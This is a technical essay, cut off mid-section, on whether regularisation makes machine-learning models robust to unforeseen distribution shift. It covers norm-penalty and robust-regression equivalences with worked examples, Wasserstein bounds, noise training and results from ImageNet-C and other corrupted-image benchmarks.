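# Regularisation and robustness to unanticipated distribution shift, and how to define robustness for an operating context

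## The question and the terms it uses

Regularisation is any change to the training of a machine-learning model that constrains the model beyond requiring it to fit the training data. Engineers use it mainly to stop a model from memorising incidental details of its training examples. They often also credit it with improving robustness, which is a model's ability to keep working when the conditions of use differ from those in the training data, including conditions that nobody foresaw.

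Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) expressed this belief in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of machine-learning assurance, the practice of gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. They wrote that regularisation can make a model more robust "without knowledge of the possible deviations from the training data set", but conceded in the same sentence that understanding robustness "in a contextually meaningful manner" was still an open challenge. The journal version, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2021, keeps both statements.

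The phrase about possible deviations relates to a difficulty described earlier in the survey. Engineers can also seek robustness by adding altered examples to the training data, but then they have to anticipate every way the world might differ from that data. Regularisation seems to remove that requirement. If it does, it is very useful for building systems that must withstand flooded roads or failed sensors, to use the survey's examples.

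In the survey, the open challenge has the code ML06 and the label "Inferring contextual robustness from evaluation metrics". The sentence concerns what robustness means for a particular use, whereas the label concerns the slightly different problem of how to judge that robustness from test scores. That problem cannot be solved until the meaning of robustness is settled. Ashmore and colleagues point out that, for a model in an autonomous car, robustness to image contrast is less meaningful than robustness to the weather. They add that a proof covering every small change around one image is of little help to an engineer working out which real changes the system can tolerate.

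### The evidence behind the claim

The hopeful half of the sentence has no citation of its own. The paragraph around it cites a textbook and a single experimental paper, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Ashmore and colleagues describe the method in that paper as a form of batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training) which penalises "parameter sensitivity". The description is mistaken. Ross and Doshi-Velez did put batch normalisation in their networks, but in all of them, the undefended ones included, so it cannot explain any difference between them. They penalised sensitivity to the input. Their training procedure minimises

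H(y, ŷ) + λ ‖∇ₓH(y, ŷ)‖²

where H is the ordinary training loss, a measure of how far the predictions ŷ lie from the correct labels y. The second term is large when a tiny change to the pixels x would change the loss a lot, and the number λ sets how much that counts.

They tested the idea on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers and the letter-recognition set notMNIST. The perturbations were adversarial, meaning slight alterations computed to make a model err. The main attack changes every pixel by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Networks trained with the penalty performed well on images designed to fool other networks. At values of ε above 0.3, they generally did better than networks given adversarial training, a rival defence that mixes adversarial images into the training set. They still appeared vulnerable to attacks computed on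 the penalised networks themselves.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tried a range of values for λ and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation images altered by the same main attack, provided that accuracy on normal images stayed at 97 per cent or more of its usual level. They were therefore tuning λ for a perturbation they already knew. The penalty also helped against an attack that steers the network towards a specified wrong answer. This extends the result only slightly, because that attack uses gradients of nearly the same kind as the ones the penalty shrinks. They thought this sort of smoothness was unlikely to fix every case of a network getting right answers for wrong reasons. The paper is decent evidence that a penalty can protect against a small perturbation its designers had in mind, but it has no bearing on flooded roads or anything else they had not thought of.

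### What regularisation does

The objective above has the shape of most textbook regularisation. Ghodsi, in *Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the classical version, in which the penalty measures the size of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In general form, training minimises

training loss + λ × penalty

Suppose one candidate model has a training loss of 0.10 and squared weights summing to 50, while another has a loss of 0.12 and squared weights summing to 10. With the penalty strength λ at 0.0001, the totals are 0.105 and 0.121, so the first model has the lower total. With λ at 0.001, they are 0.15 and 0.13, so the second does. The formula doesn't set λ, so someone has to choose it, usually by training with several values and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, a portion of the examples not used directly in training.

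The ℓ2 weight penalty, used in ridge regression, adds up the squares of the weights, and the ℓ1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Other forms of regularisation have no explicit penalty. Dropout switches off a different random subset of a network's neurons at each training step, so that the network cannot depend heavily on any one of them. Early stopping ends training once the error on validation data begins to rise. According to Duke University's *Improving Neural Network Generalization*, this restrains the weights because training starts them at small random values and moves them only a limited distance at each step. A short run therefore leaves them near where they began, much as a weight penalty would.

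The remaining forms work through the inputs. Engineers can add random noise to the training examples, or to the signals inside the network, which encourages the model to give the same answer to slightly different inputs. A penalty on input sensitivity, like the one Ross and Doshi-Velez used, encourages the same behaviour through an added term in the loss. Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of its examples, such as an X-ray that has been mirrored or had its contrast changed.

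Whether augmentation counts as regularisation is debatable. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, count it as the simplest regularisation technique. Ashmore and colleagues treat it separately because someone has to specify the deviations before the altered copies can cover them. That is a fair reason, but it also applies, less strongly, to other forms of regularisation. Someone who penalises input sensitivity is guessing that small pixel changes should not alter the answer, and someone who adds noise has to choose its size and pattern. Regularisation without any knowledge of the deviations may therefore be rarer than the phrase suggests. Even the simplest penalty favours some models over others, and it helps only where the favoured models suit the new conditions.

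### Why shift is a different problem

Goodfellow (2016), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, defines regularisation as a modification intended to lower error on new data but not on the training data. It was meant to solve overfitting, in which a flexible model reaches a low training loss by learning quirks of its sample that the next sample will not repeat. A penalty discourages the model from learning those quirks. The theory assumes that the next sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution, and the validation data used to set the penalty's strength, λ, normally come from the same pool as well. Freiesleben and Grote accordingly discuss regularisation as a means to good performance when training and use share one distribution. Even in that setting, the classical account does not always hold. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains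 that a deep network can fit its training data perfectly and still do better on new data when engineers make it more expressive.

This argument fails under a distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model that detects COVID-19 from X-rays by relying on clinicians' handwritten annotations, which will be missing from the images it is used on. The annotations are a spurious cue, meaning that they predict the answer in the training data but not in the conditions of use. They also predict it throughout the validation data, so they are not a quirk of one sample. A weight penalty does not specifically target them, and a value of λ that happened to suppress them would probably lower the validation score. If the annotations are easier to detect than the state of the lungs, a preference for simple models might even make the model rely on them more.

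Regularisation looks more promising for other shifts, such as those that move inputs only slightly. A model whose output changes slowly with its input will then change its answers only slightly, whichever way the inputs moved. So whether regularisation helps should depend on the kind of shift.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relation p(y | x) between an input x and its correct answer y stays the same. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

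In a concept shift, the relation p(y | x) changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. A model trained on one region's usage will mislabel the same drink in regions that use a different name. Constraining the model's weights cannot correct this error if the training data never linked that name to the drink.

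An unanticipated shift is one that played no part in choosing the training data, the regulariser, its strength or the stopping point. Suppose a model learned in 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms, when dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated several times and both symptoms had become less common among patients. Nobody assembling data in 2020 could have taken this into account. Freiesleben and Grote classify this case as label shift, a change in how common each answer is. Because the relationship between symptoms and diagnosis changed, it is at least partly a concept shift.

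Whether a shift is unanticipated depends on how people built the model, so the same new conditions can be unanticipated for one model and anticipated for another. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diabetic eye disease that had performed as well as certified ophthalmologists but could not grade many of the photographs taken in Thai clinics because the lighting was poor. If its developers had darkened some of the training photographs, or chosen the regularisation strength λ by testing the model on dark ones, the poor lighting would have been an anticipated shift.

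### What a claim of robustness has to name

To call a model robust, full stop, leaves out most of what a user needs to know. On Freiesleben and Grote's account a claim of robustness names a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that varies. It also has a domain, which is the range of variation it covers, and a tolerance, which is the amount of change in the target that the user will accept. They write the condition roughly as

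d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance. The function d measures how far the target has moved, and "do" means that someone sets the modifier to the value m, either actually or hypothetically. For the autonomous car, T might be accuracy at reading road signs, M the weather, D every density of fog down to a visibility of 100 metres, and α a loss of two percentage points. If M were contrast instead of weather, the claim would still be well formed, but it would be much less useful to a passenger.

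This provides a template for what the survey left unspecified. Contextual robustness is acceptable performance across a stated range of changes that are meaningful in the operating context. The operating context is the conditions, users, equipment and consequences of error that a deployed model meets. Some later work fills in the template for one modifier at a time, as the DeepCert method does with haze. Other work fills it in for a whole product through an operational design domain, the written statement of the conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work.

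The definition requires acceptable performance because stability alone is easy to achieve. If λ is large enough, a weight penalty pushes the weights so close to zero that the model gives every input nearly the same answer, which makes it stable but useless. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw something similar in their over-regularised networks, which tended to be equally accurate on normal and altered images but were slow to reach good accuracy on the normal ones.

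Freiesleben and Grote argue that a universal domain makes little sense, since any model's performance drops under some set of conditions. Robustness to unanticipated shift therefore cannot mean robustness to every possible shift. Read this way, the survey's claim about regularisation has a target and a modifier but no domain. Researchers can still test the claim by training the model first and specifying the domain afterwards.

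### When a shift counts as unanticipated

The order matters because the person running such a test has to know the shift, but the model must be built without using that knowledge. Research on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about images, shows how easily this rule is broken. The benchmark VQA-CP rearranges an existing dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, in order to catch models that guess from the wording and ignore the image. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, examined the methods that had scored well on it, several of which were regularisers. Most relied on knowing how the test set differed from the training set. Because the benchmark had no official validation data, almost all of them also used the shifted test set to select the model. Teney and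 colleagues then built some deliberately crude methods, and one that produced its answers at random beat the best published results on some types of question.

They found that the choice of settings and stopping point had a very large effect on accuracy for yes/no and number questions. They also expected the settings that suit a shifted test set to differ greatly from those that suit the training data. This is a problem for engineers who cannot foresee the shift, because they can tune only on the training distribution. The same problem arises in mechanics. According to *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), earlier algorithms for coping with shift owed their reported gains to penalty weights that researchers had tuned on the test environments. The paper uses "unseen" only for environments that played no part in selecting or tuning any setting.

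Readers of any experiment in this field should therefore ask whether the experimenters knew about the shift when they chose the regulariser and its strength, λ. Knowledge of the shift may have influenced only one of these choices. For example, a team may set λ on ordinary validation data but pick its regulariser because it counters a well-known flaw in the benchmark. Ross and Doshi-Velez used such knowledge for both choices, since they picked their penalty with adversarial examples in mind and set its strength on them. An experiment that relies on this knowledge can still show that a suitable λ exists, but not that an engineer without the shifted data would have found it.

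## Norm penalties in linear models and the perturbations they guard against

The claim that regularisation gives robustness has the strongest theoretical support in linear models, where penalising the size of the weights is equivalent to training against the worst change to the data within a certain limit. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) gave an early version of this result in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, and later researchers extended it from changes in a data set to changes in a distribution.

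A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The training inputs form a matrix X, with one row per example and one column per feature. If y is the list of correct answers and w is the list of weights, the predictions are Xw and the errors are r = y − Xw. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise ‖r‖, the square root of the sum of the squared errors.

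Now suppose that the inputs might really be X + Δ, where Δ is a table of unknown changes. Nobody can prepare for every possible Δ, so the engineer assumes that it belongs to some set U, known as the uncertainty set. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, describe this set as the user's belief about the uncertainty in the data. Robust regression looks for the weights whose worst-case error is smallest:

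minimise over w the maximum over Δ in U of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖

Each candidate w is therefore judged on the Δ that does it the most harm.

In statistics, "robust" more often means resistant to gross corruption, such as a few records that are completely wrong. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) contrasts this with the uncertainty-set approach, which concerns perturbations around data that are roughly right.

### The worst perturbation of the data

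Let U contain every Δ whose Frobenius norm is at most ρ. The Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖F is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table, so ρ is a single budget for the changes to all examples and features together. For any weights w,

max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ = ‖y − Xw‖ + ρ‖w‖

The right-hand side is the ordinary error plus a penalty on the length of the weights.

To prove this, first show that no Δ in the set can do more damage. The new errors are r − Δw. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths (the triangle inequality), and multiplying w by Δ gives a vector no longer than ‖Δ‖F‖w‖. So

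‖r − Δw‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖Δw‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖Δ‖F‖w‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ρ‖w‖

It remains to find a Δ that does this much damage. Take

Δ* = −ρ r wᵀ / (‖r‖‖w‖)

Δ* changes feature j of example i in proportion to that example's error times that feature's weight. The Frobenius norm of r wᵀ is ‖r‖‖w‖, so Δ* has norm ρ. Multiplying Δ* by w gives −ρ‖w‖ r/‖r‖, so the new error vector points in the same direction as the old one and is longer by ρ‖w‖. If the original errors are all zero, any vector of length 1 can replace r/‖r‖. If the weights are all zero, changing the inputs has no effect and both sides equal ‖y‖.

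For a numerical example, take two training inputs, (1, 2) and (2, 1), with correct answers 19 and 16. A candidate model with weights (3, 4) predicts 11 and 10, so its errors are 8 and 6 and their length is 10. The weights have length 5. With ρ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, and the worst perturbation is

Δ* = (−0.048, −0.064) for the first input and (−0.036, −0.048) for the second

The inputs become (0.952, 1.936) and (1.964, 0.952), and the predictions fall to 10.6 and 9.7. The errors are then 8.4 and 6.3, so the error vector has length 10.5. This is an increase of 0.5, exactly the amount that the penalty added. The same changes with opposite signs would have reduced the length to 9.5.

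El Ghaoui and Lebret allowed the answers y to vary as well as the inputs. If the two share the budget ρ, the same proof applies with one extra weight fixed at −1, and the penalty becomes ρ√(‖w‖² + 1), which is about 0.51 in the example. The penalty is ρ even when all the weights are zero, because no choice of weights can protect the model from changes in the answers.

Ridge regression squares both terms, minimising ‖r‖² + λ‖w‖². Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, point out that squaring the error only changes the size of the coefficient that gives a particular solution. For ridge regression, setting the derivatives of the two objectives to zero shows that a fit with penalty strength λ is also the robust solution for

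ρ = λ‖w‖/‖r‖

where w and r come from the fitted model. A fit with λ = 0.2, weights of length 5 and errors of length 10 would thus guard against perturbations up to 0.1. An engineer who chooses λ by validation gets whatever ρ this formula produces, which need not resemble the errors that will occur in use. El Ghaoui and Lebret worked in the other direction, starting from a known bound on the perturbations and computing the regularisation parameter from it.

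### Perturbing each feature separately

The lasso uses the ℓ1 penalty instead. It sets some weights exactly to zero, so, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains, it also selects features. Xu and colleagues found the uncertainty set that corresponds to it. They gave each feature its own budget, so that the column of changes to feature j, δⱼ, can have any length up to cⱼ regardless of what happens to the other columns. The worst-case error is then

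‖y − Xw‖ + c₁|w₁| + c₂|w₂| + …

With equal budgets, this is the ordinary lasso penalty. The proof is much the same as before. The triangle inequality gives the upper bound, and the worst perturbation shifts each column in the direction of the errors or against it, depending on the sign of that feature's weight.

In the numerical example, if each column can change by up to 0.1, the worst perturbation subtracts 0.08 from both features of the first input and 0.06 from both features of the second. The errors become 8.56 and 6.42, with length 10.7, an increase of 0.7, which equals 0.1 × (3 + 4). This perturbation has a Frobenius norm of about 0.14, so it lies outside the set that the ridge-type penalty guards against with ρ = 0.1.

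Xu and colleagues thought this kind of set would suit features that come from noisy pre-processing, where the size of the noise in each feature is known or bounded. An engineer who knows the noise distribution, or just its mean and variance, can choose budgets that the noise rarely exceeds. Robustness also explains why the lasso drops features. Roughly speaking, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every allowed perturbation. However, Xu and colleagues also proved that an algorithm which favours sparse solutions, as the lasso does, cannot be stable, meaning that a small change to the training set, such as replacing one example, can substantially change the fitted model.

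### When the equivalence fails

Bertsimas and Copenhaver proved a general version of these results. Let g be a norm that measures the errors and h a norm that measures the weights. Let the uncertainty set contain every Δ for which g(Δv) is at most λh(v) for every vector v. The worst-case error is then exactly g(y − Xw) + λh(w). So every norm penalty has a matching uncertainty set, at least when the loss is also a norm.

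The converse is false, because an engineer can easily describe a reasonable uncertainty set that matches no penalty of this kind. Suppose that each number in X might be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. This is probably the most natural way to describe an imprecise instrument. In the example, each prediction can then move by 0.7, the errors rise to 8.7 and 6.7, and their length is about 10.98. The lasso penalty with λ = 0.1 gives only 10.7. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that, for n examples, the worst case lies between

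‖r‖ + λ‖w‖₁ and ‖r‖ + √n λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With two examples the upper limit is 10.99. With 10,000 examples the penalty at the upper limit is a hundred times the penalty at the lower one. Adjusting λ does not necessarily solve the problem, because when the equivalence fails the robust problem and the penalised problem may have no solution in common at any penalty strength. In this case changing the loss does solve it. If the engineer minimises the sum of the absolute errors, the worst case is exactly that sum plus nλ‖w‖₁.

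Bertsimas and Copenhaver describe the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, as a defence against entry-by-entry changes to the data matrix plus changes to the whole matrix. But their own counterexample shows that the lasso (ℓ1) part corresponds to changes limited column by column.

### From perturbed data to perturbed distributions

The perturbations so far have altered a fixed list of training inputs. A guarantee about distribution shift needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as earth spread over the space of possible examples. It is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. With 100 training examples, each holds a hundredth of the earth, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 allows every example to move by 0.1,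 or a single example to move by 10 while the rest stay put.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, trained linear models against the worst distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. They showed that the worst expected loss is

average training loss + ρ × L × ‖w‖*

Here L is the steepest slope of the loss, and ‖w‖* is a norm of the weights that depends on how the engineer measures the distance between inputs. If the engineer uses straight-line distance, ‖w‖* is the length of w, and if they use the largest change in any one feature, it is the sum of the absolute weights. A penalty on the weights thus corresponds to a particular way of measuring distance between inputs.

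The upper bound holds because moving an input by a distance t changes a linear prediction by at most t‖w‖*, and so changes the loss by at most L × t‖w‖*. If the inputs move by at most ρ on average, the average loss therefore rises by at most ρL‖w‖*. In the numerical example, suppose the loss is the absolute error, which has a slope of 1. Its average starts at (8 + 6)/2 = 7. Subtracting (0.06, 0.08) from both inputs moves each by 0.1 and lowers each prediction by 0.5, so the average error rises to 7.5. Moving only the first input, by 0.2 in the same direction, also gives 7.5.

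The exact result requires a linear model and a convex loss whose slope never exceeds some fixed L (a Lipschitz loss). The absolute error satisfies this, as do the logistic loss and the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The squared error does not, because its slope grows without limit. Inputs must also be free to take any real value. If they are confined to a range, as pixel brightness is, the formula still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss but may overstate it. For neural networks, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues showed only that a penalised problem approximates the robust one.

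The remaining assumption is that labels cannot change. To recover the standard penalties, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had to make the transport cost of changing a label infinite, so that probability mass moves only between inputs. They found this counterintuitive, since it means that classical regularisation implicitly assumes there is no uncertainty in the labels. If the cost of flipping a label is finite, robust classification has a different training problem, which also includes the loss on the wrong label.

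Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, made the same assumption about labels and extended the result to squared error. They charged for the square of the distance each input moves. With a budget of δ, the worst expected squared error is

(√(average squared error) + √δ ‖w‖*)²

so the penalty strength λ is √δ. Depending on the distance between inputs, this gives, among others, the square-root lasso, a variant of the lasso in which the error term is not squared.

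The logistic loss approaches its steepest slope only at infinity, so no distribution reaches the worst case. A sequence of distributions approaches it by moving an ever smaller fraction of one training example ever further away. These distributions hardly resemble the shifts caused by fog on a road or a new camera, although the guarantee also covers more ordinary shifts of the same Wasserstein size.

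Blanchet and colleagues choose the smallest radius for which, with a stated level of confidence, the true weights are optimal for some distribution inside the set. For the square-root lasso with ten features and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives a λ of about 0.77 for 100 examples and 0.077 for 10,000, because λ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This suits sampling error, since a larger sample resembles its source more closely. But the difference between sunny training roads and flooded ones doesn't shrink with more pictures of sunny roads. An engineer can set a larger radius to allow for a shift, although that requires some idea of its size. On simulated and real data, Blanchet and colleagues' rule performed about as well as choosing λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the model on held-out training data. That result is encouraging for the theory of overfitting, but it gives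 no reason to think that either method allows for a real shift.

### Random noise instead of the worst case

Engineers often add random noise to training inputs rather than computing the worst change. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding noise also approximates a penalty. The noise has mean zero and variance η² in each input feature, and is uncorrelated across features. Gaussian noise is the usual example, but the proof doesn't require it.

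Bishop expanded the network's output in powers of the noise. The terms proportional to the noise average out. To order η², the expected squared error then gains two terms, one containing the squared slopes of the output and the other its curvature multiplied by the prediction error. At the optimum, the network's output is almost exactly the average correct answer for each input, so the curvature term vanishes to this order. What remains is

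η² × the average of the squared slopes of the output with respect to the inputs

apart from the factor of ½ that Bishop puts in front of both the error and the penalty. The result holds for small noise and plenty of data, and for a network flexible enough to learn that average answer. The penalty is a close relative of Ross and Doshi-Velez's, which acts on the slope of the loss instead of the output.

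In a linear model the slopes are the weights, so the penalty is the squared length of w. The lecture slides *Approximation and fitting* show, by multiplying out the expected squared error, that the result is exact for these models with noise of any size, so training with noise is the same method as ridge regression.

Random noise does much less damage than the worst perturbation of the same size. In the numerical example, if each of the four inputs receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical Frobenius norm of the noise is 0.1, the same as the earlier budget. The expected squared error then rises from 100 to 100.125, which corresponds to an error length of about 10.006. The worst perturbation of that size raised the error length to 10.5. A model that copes well with added noise may therefore still do badly on a systematic change of the same size. Experiments on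 images test how far the benefits of added noise extend to other corruptions.

### Shifts outside the uncertainty set

Ashmore and colleagues' claim is partly true for linear models. The engineer doesn't need to know which perturbation will happen, because the bound holds for every perturbation in the set. But someone has to choose the norm and λ, which determine the set. The guarantee is also only a bound on the error, and even the smallest achievable bound could be unacceptably large.

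If the Wasserstein distance does not allow labels to change, every distribution in the Wasserstein set has the same label proportions as the training data. A shift that makes one diagnosis more common is therefore outside the set at any radius. A concept shift is usually outside it too, unless the radius is large enough to move examples from one input to another and so imitate a change of labels.

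Many covariate shifts also fall outside the set of perturbations that a norm penalty guards against. Suppose that house prices are exactly twice the floor area, and that a model trained on houses with an area near 1 is used on houses with an area of 10. The relation between area and price is the same, but the larger houses have prices that never appeared in training. If a penalty has shrunk the weight from 2 to 1.8, the error is about 0.2 on the small houses and 2 on the large ones. Without the penalty there would have been no error. A norm penalty is better suited to movement along a nuisance direction, in which inputs change in use while the correct answer stays the same, as when a sensor drifts. The ridge penalty allows equally for movement in every direction, whether or not the answer stays the same.

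Increasing the radius doesn't remove this limitation. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Dimming all of them by 0.1 moves the photograph a straight-line distance of about 39. Painting over a stop sign that fills 50 by 50 pixels changes 7,500 numbers. If each changes by 0.4, the photograph moves only about 35. An uncertainty set large enough to include the dimmed photograph therefore also includes the one with no sign, and under the guarantee, "stop sign" is the correct answer for both.

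## Noise and smoothness penalties on corrupted photographs

The exact guarantees for linear models do not hold for deep networks, so only experiments can show whether a penalty makes an image classifier robust to unforeseen conditions. For these experiments, researchers have mostly used the ImageNet-C benchmark and smaller versions of it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which is built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels.

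### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich used algorithms to corrupt ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways. Three are kinds of noise and four are kinds of blur. Another four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The rest alter the contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG file. Each has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions in all.

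A classifier's score on one type of corruption is

(sum of its error rates at the five severities) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

where AlexNet is an older network that serves as the yardstick. The average over all 15 types, written as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7. Its score on fog was 66. AlexNet misclassified 81.9 per cent of the foggy photographs, so ResNet-50 misclassified about 54 per cent of them, against 24 per cent of the clean ones.

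The benchmark's rules prohibit training networks on its corruptions. Other distortions, such as uniform noise, are allowed, and anyone who does train on the test corruptions should say so. Hendrycks and Dietterich set this rule because earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types, so a network trained on the test corruptions would get a score that overstated its robustness to new ones. People cope easily with a photo filter they have never seen before, and the benchmark was meant to measure the same ability in networks. It includes four additional corruptions for choosing settings, among them speckle noise and a lens spattered with rain or mud.

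This rule made ImageNet-C look like a direct test of robustness to unforeseen change. The benchmark also gave everyone the same images and the same metric, which made it harder to report only the corruptions on which a method did well. But the rule restricts only the network's training data, and researchers can still pick a regulariser to suit the published list of corruptions. The list is also uneven. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that it has three noises and four blurs but no occlusions, translations or rotations. A method that only makes a network less sensitive to fine detail could therefore improve almost half of the score.

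### A penalty on the Jacobian

Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the slope of the loss. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the slopes of all the network's outputs instead. A classifier f turns an image x into one score per class. Its Jacobian J(x) is a table whose entry for class c and pixel i is ∂f_c/∂xᵢ, the rate at which that class's score changes with that pixel. If the pixels change by a small amount ε, the scores change by about J(x)ε. Training minimises

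training loss + (λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖F²

In a linear model this is the ridge penalty. In a deep network the slopes differ from image to image, and computing all of them takes one backward pass through the network per class. Hoffman and colleagues avoided this cost with the identity

‖J(x)‖F² = C × average of ‖vJ(x)‖² over random directions v of length 1

where C is the number of classes. One random direction per image gave nearly the same results as the full calculation, and on handwritten digits training took only about 1.3 times as long as usual.

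On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the penalty cut the norm of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 and left accuracy at about 99 per cent. The network withstood white noise, which is independent Gaussian noise on every pixel, better than networks trained with a weight penalty or dropout, but Hoffman and colleagues had chosen λ partly for its performance on white noise. They used the same λ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and again found that the penalty improved robustness to white noise.

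On ImageNet, however, Hoffman and colleagues saw no visible improvement against white noise when they trained a ResNet-18 once at each of three penalty strengths, although the penalty still helped against adversarial attacks. They suggested that the network might already be robust to noise without the penalty. That seems doubtful, because an ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified about 77 per cent of photographs with Gaussian noise in Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, averaged over the five severities, though the noise levels in the two experiments may differ.

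Hoffman and colleagues tested one shift that was unlike noise, although they did not use ImageNet-C. They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 80.4 per cent without regularisation, 81.3 with the Jacobian penalty, 81.9 with dropout, 83.3 with a weight penalty and 85.7 with all three. The gain from the Jacobian penalty alone is within the margin of error, but the combined gain of about five points is not, and there is no sign that anyone tuned the settings on USPS. This modestly supports the survey's claim about regularisation, but the two collections are quite similar, and Hoffman and colleagues called the evidence preliminary.

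### Consistency under Gaussian noise

A consistency penalty compares the network's answers on two versions of the same image. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, minimised

training loss + λ × average of D(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and δ is Gaussian noise. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For each noisy copy, the algorithm draws a noise level σ at random between 0 and σmax.

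For small noise, the divergence is roughly half the squared change in the network's log-probabilities, averaged over the classes. Averaging over noise of level σ gives σ²/2 times the squared slopes. Since σ² averages σmax²/3 when σ is uniform between 0 and σmax, the penalty comes to about

(σmax²/6) × Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ₓ log pₖ‖²

This is another smoothness penalty, much as Bishop's result on training with noise would lead one to expect.

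Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis tested it on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They left Gaussian noise out of the scores because the networks had trained on it. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in per cent. The last column, calculated from their figures, subtracts the noise results from the overall average.

| Images | Other noise: ordinary → penalised | All corruptions: ordinary → penalised | Average gain on corruptions other than noise |
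|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.3 → 90.9 | 77.7 → 86.3 | about 4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.6 → 68.4 | 51.1 → 62.1 | about 6 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 24.5 → 39.5 | 25.5 → 28.5 | about 1 point |

The protection against other kinds of noise is impressive and did not depend on precise tuning. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose λ and σmax for a high noise score, but all 11 combinations they report for CIFAR-10 scored at least 87 per cent on noise. The average benefit for blur, weather and digital corruptions was much smaller, and could conceal losses on some of them. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized photographs, accuracy over all corruptions rose only from 42.8 to 43.7 per cent.

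Hendrycks and Dietterich had less success with a similar method called stability training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five passes through the data, with uniform noise and a penalty on the difference between its outputs for clean and noisy images. They tried three noise strengths and three penalty strengths, and every combination had a worse mean corruption error than the original network. Robustness did not improve even on the noise corruptions. Five passes may have been too few, since Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis trained from scratch for 150. Still, the result is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that encouraging a smooth response is enough for robustness.

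Using simpler networks did not improve robustness either. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested CondenseNets, small networks with many of their weights removed, because simpler models might generalise better. One had a mean corruption error of 80.8, slightly worse than larger networks of similar accuracy, and a version with more weights removed had an error of 84.6.

One penalty, adversarial logit pairing, did help with many kinds of corruption. It penalises differences between the network's scores for an image and for an adversarial copy of it. On a version of Tiny ImageNet with gradually changing images, it made predictions flip 41 per cent less often, with improvements across noise, blur, weather and digital changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich remarked that it was rare for a method to generalise so well. But a network can have a low flip rate and still be wrong, because the rate measures only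 whether its answer stays the same.

### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Benchmark averages don't show how well training on one distortion carries over to another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images. Random guessing gives 6.25 per cent accuracy on this task.

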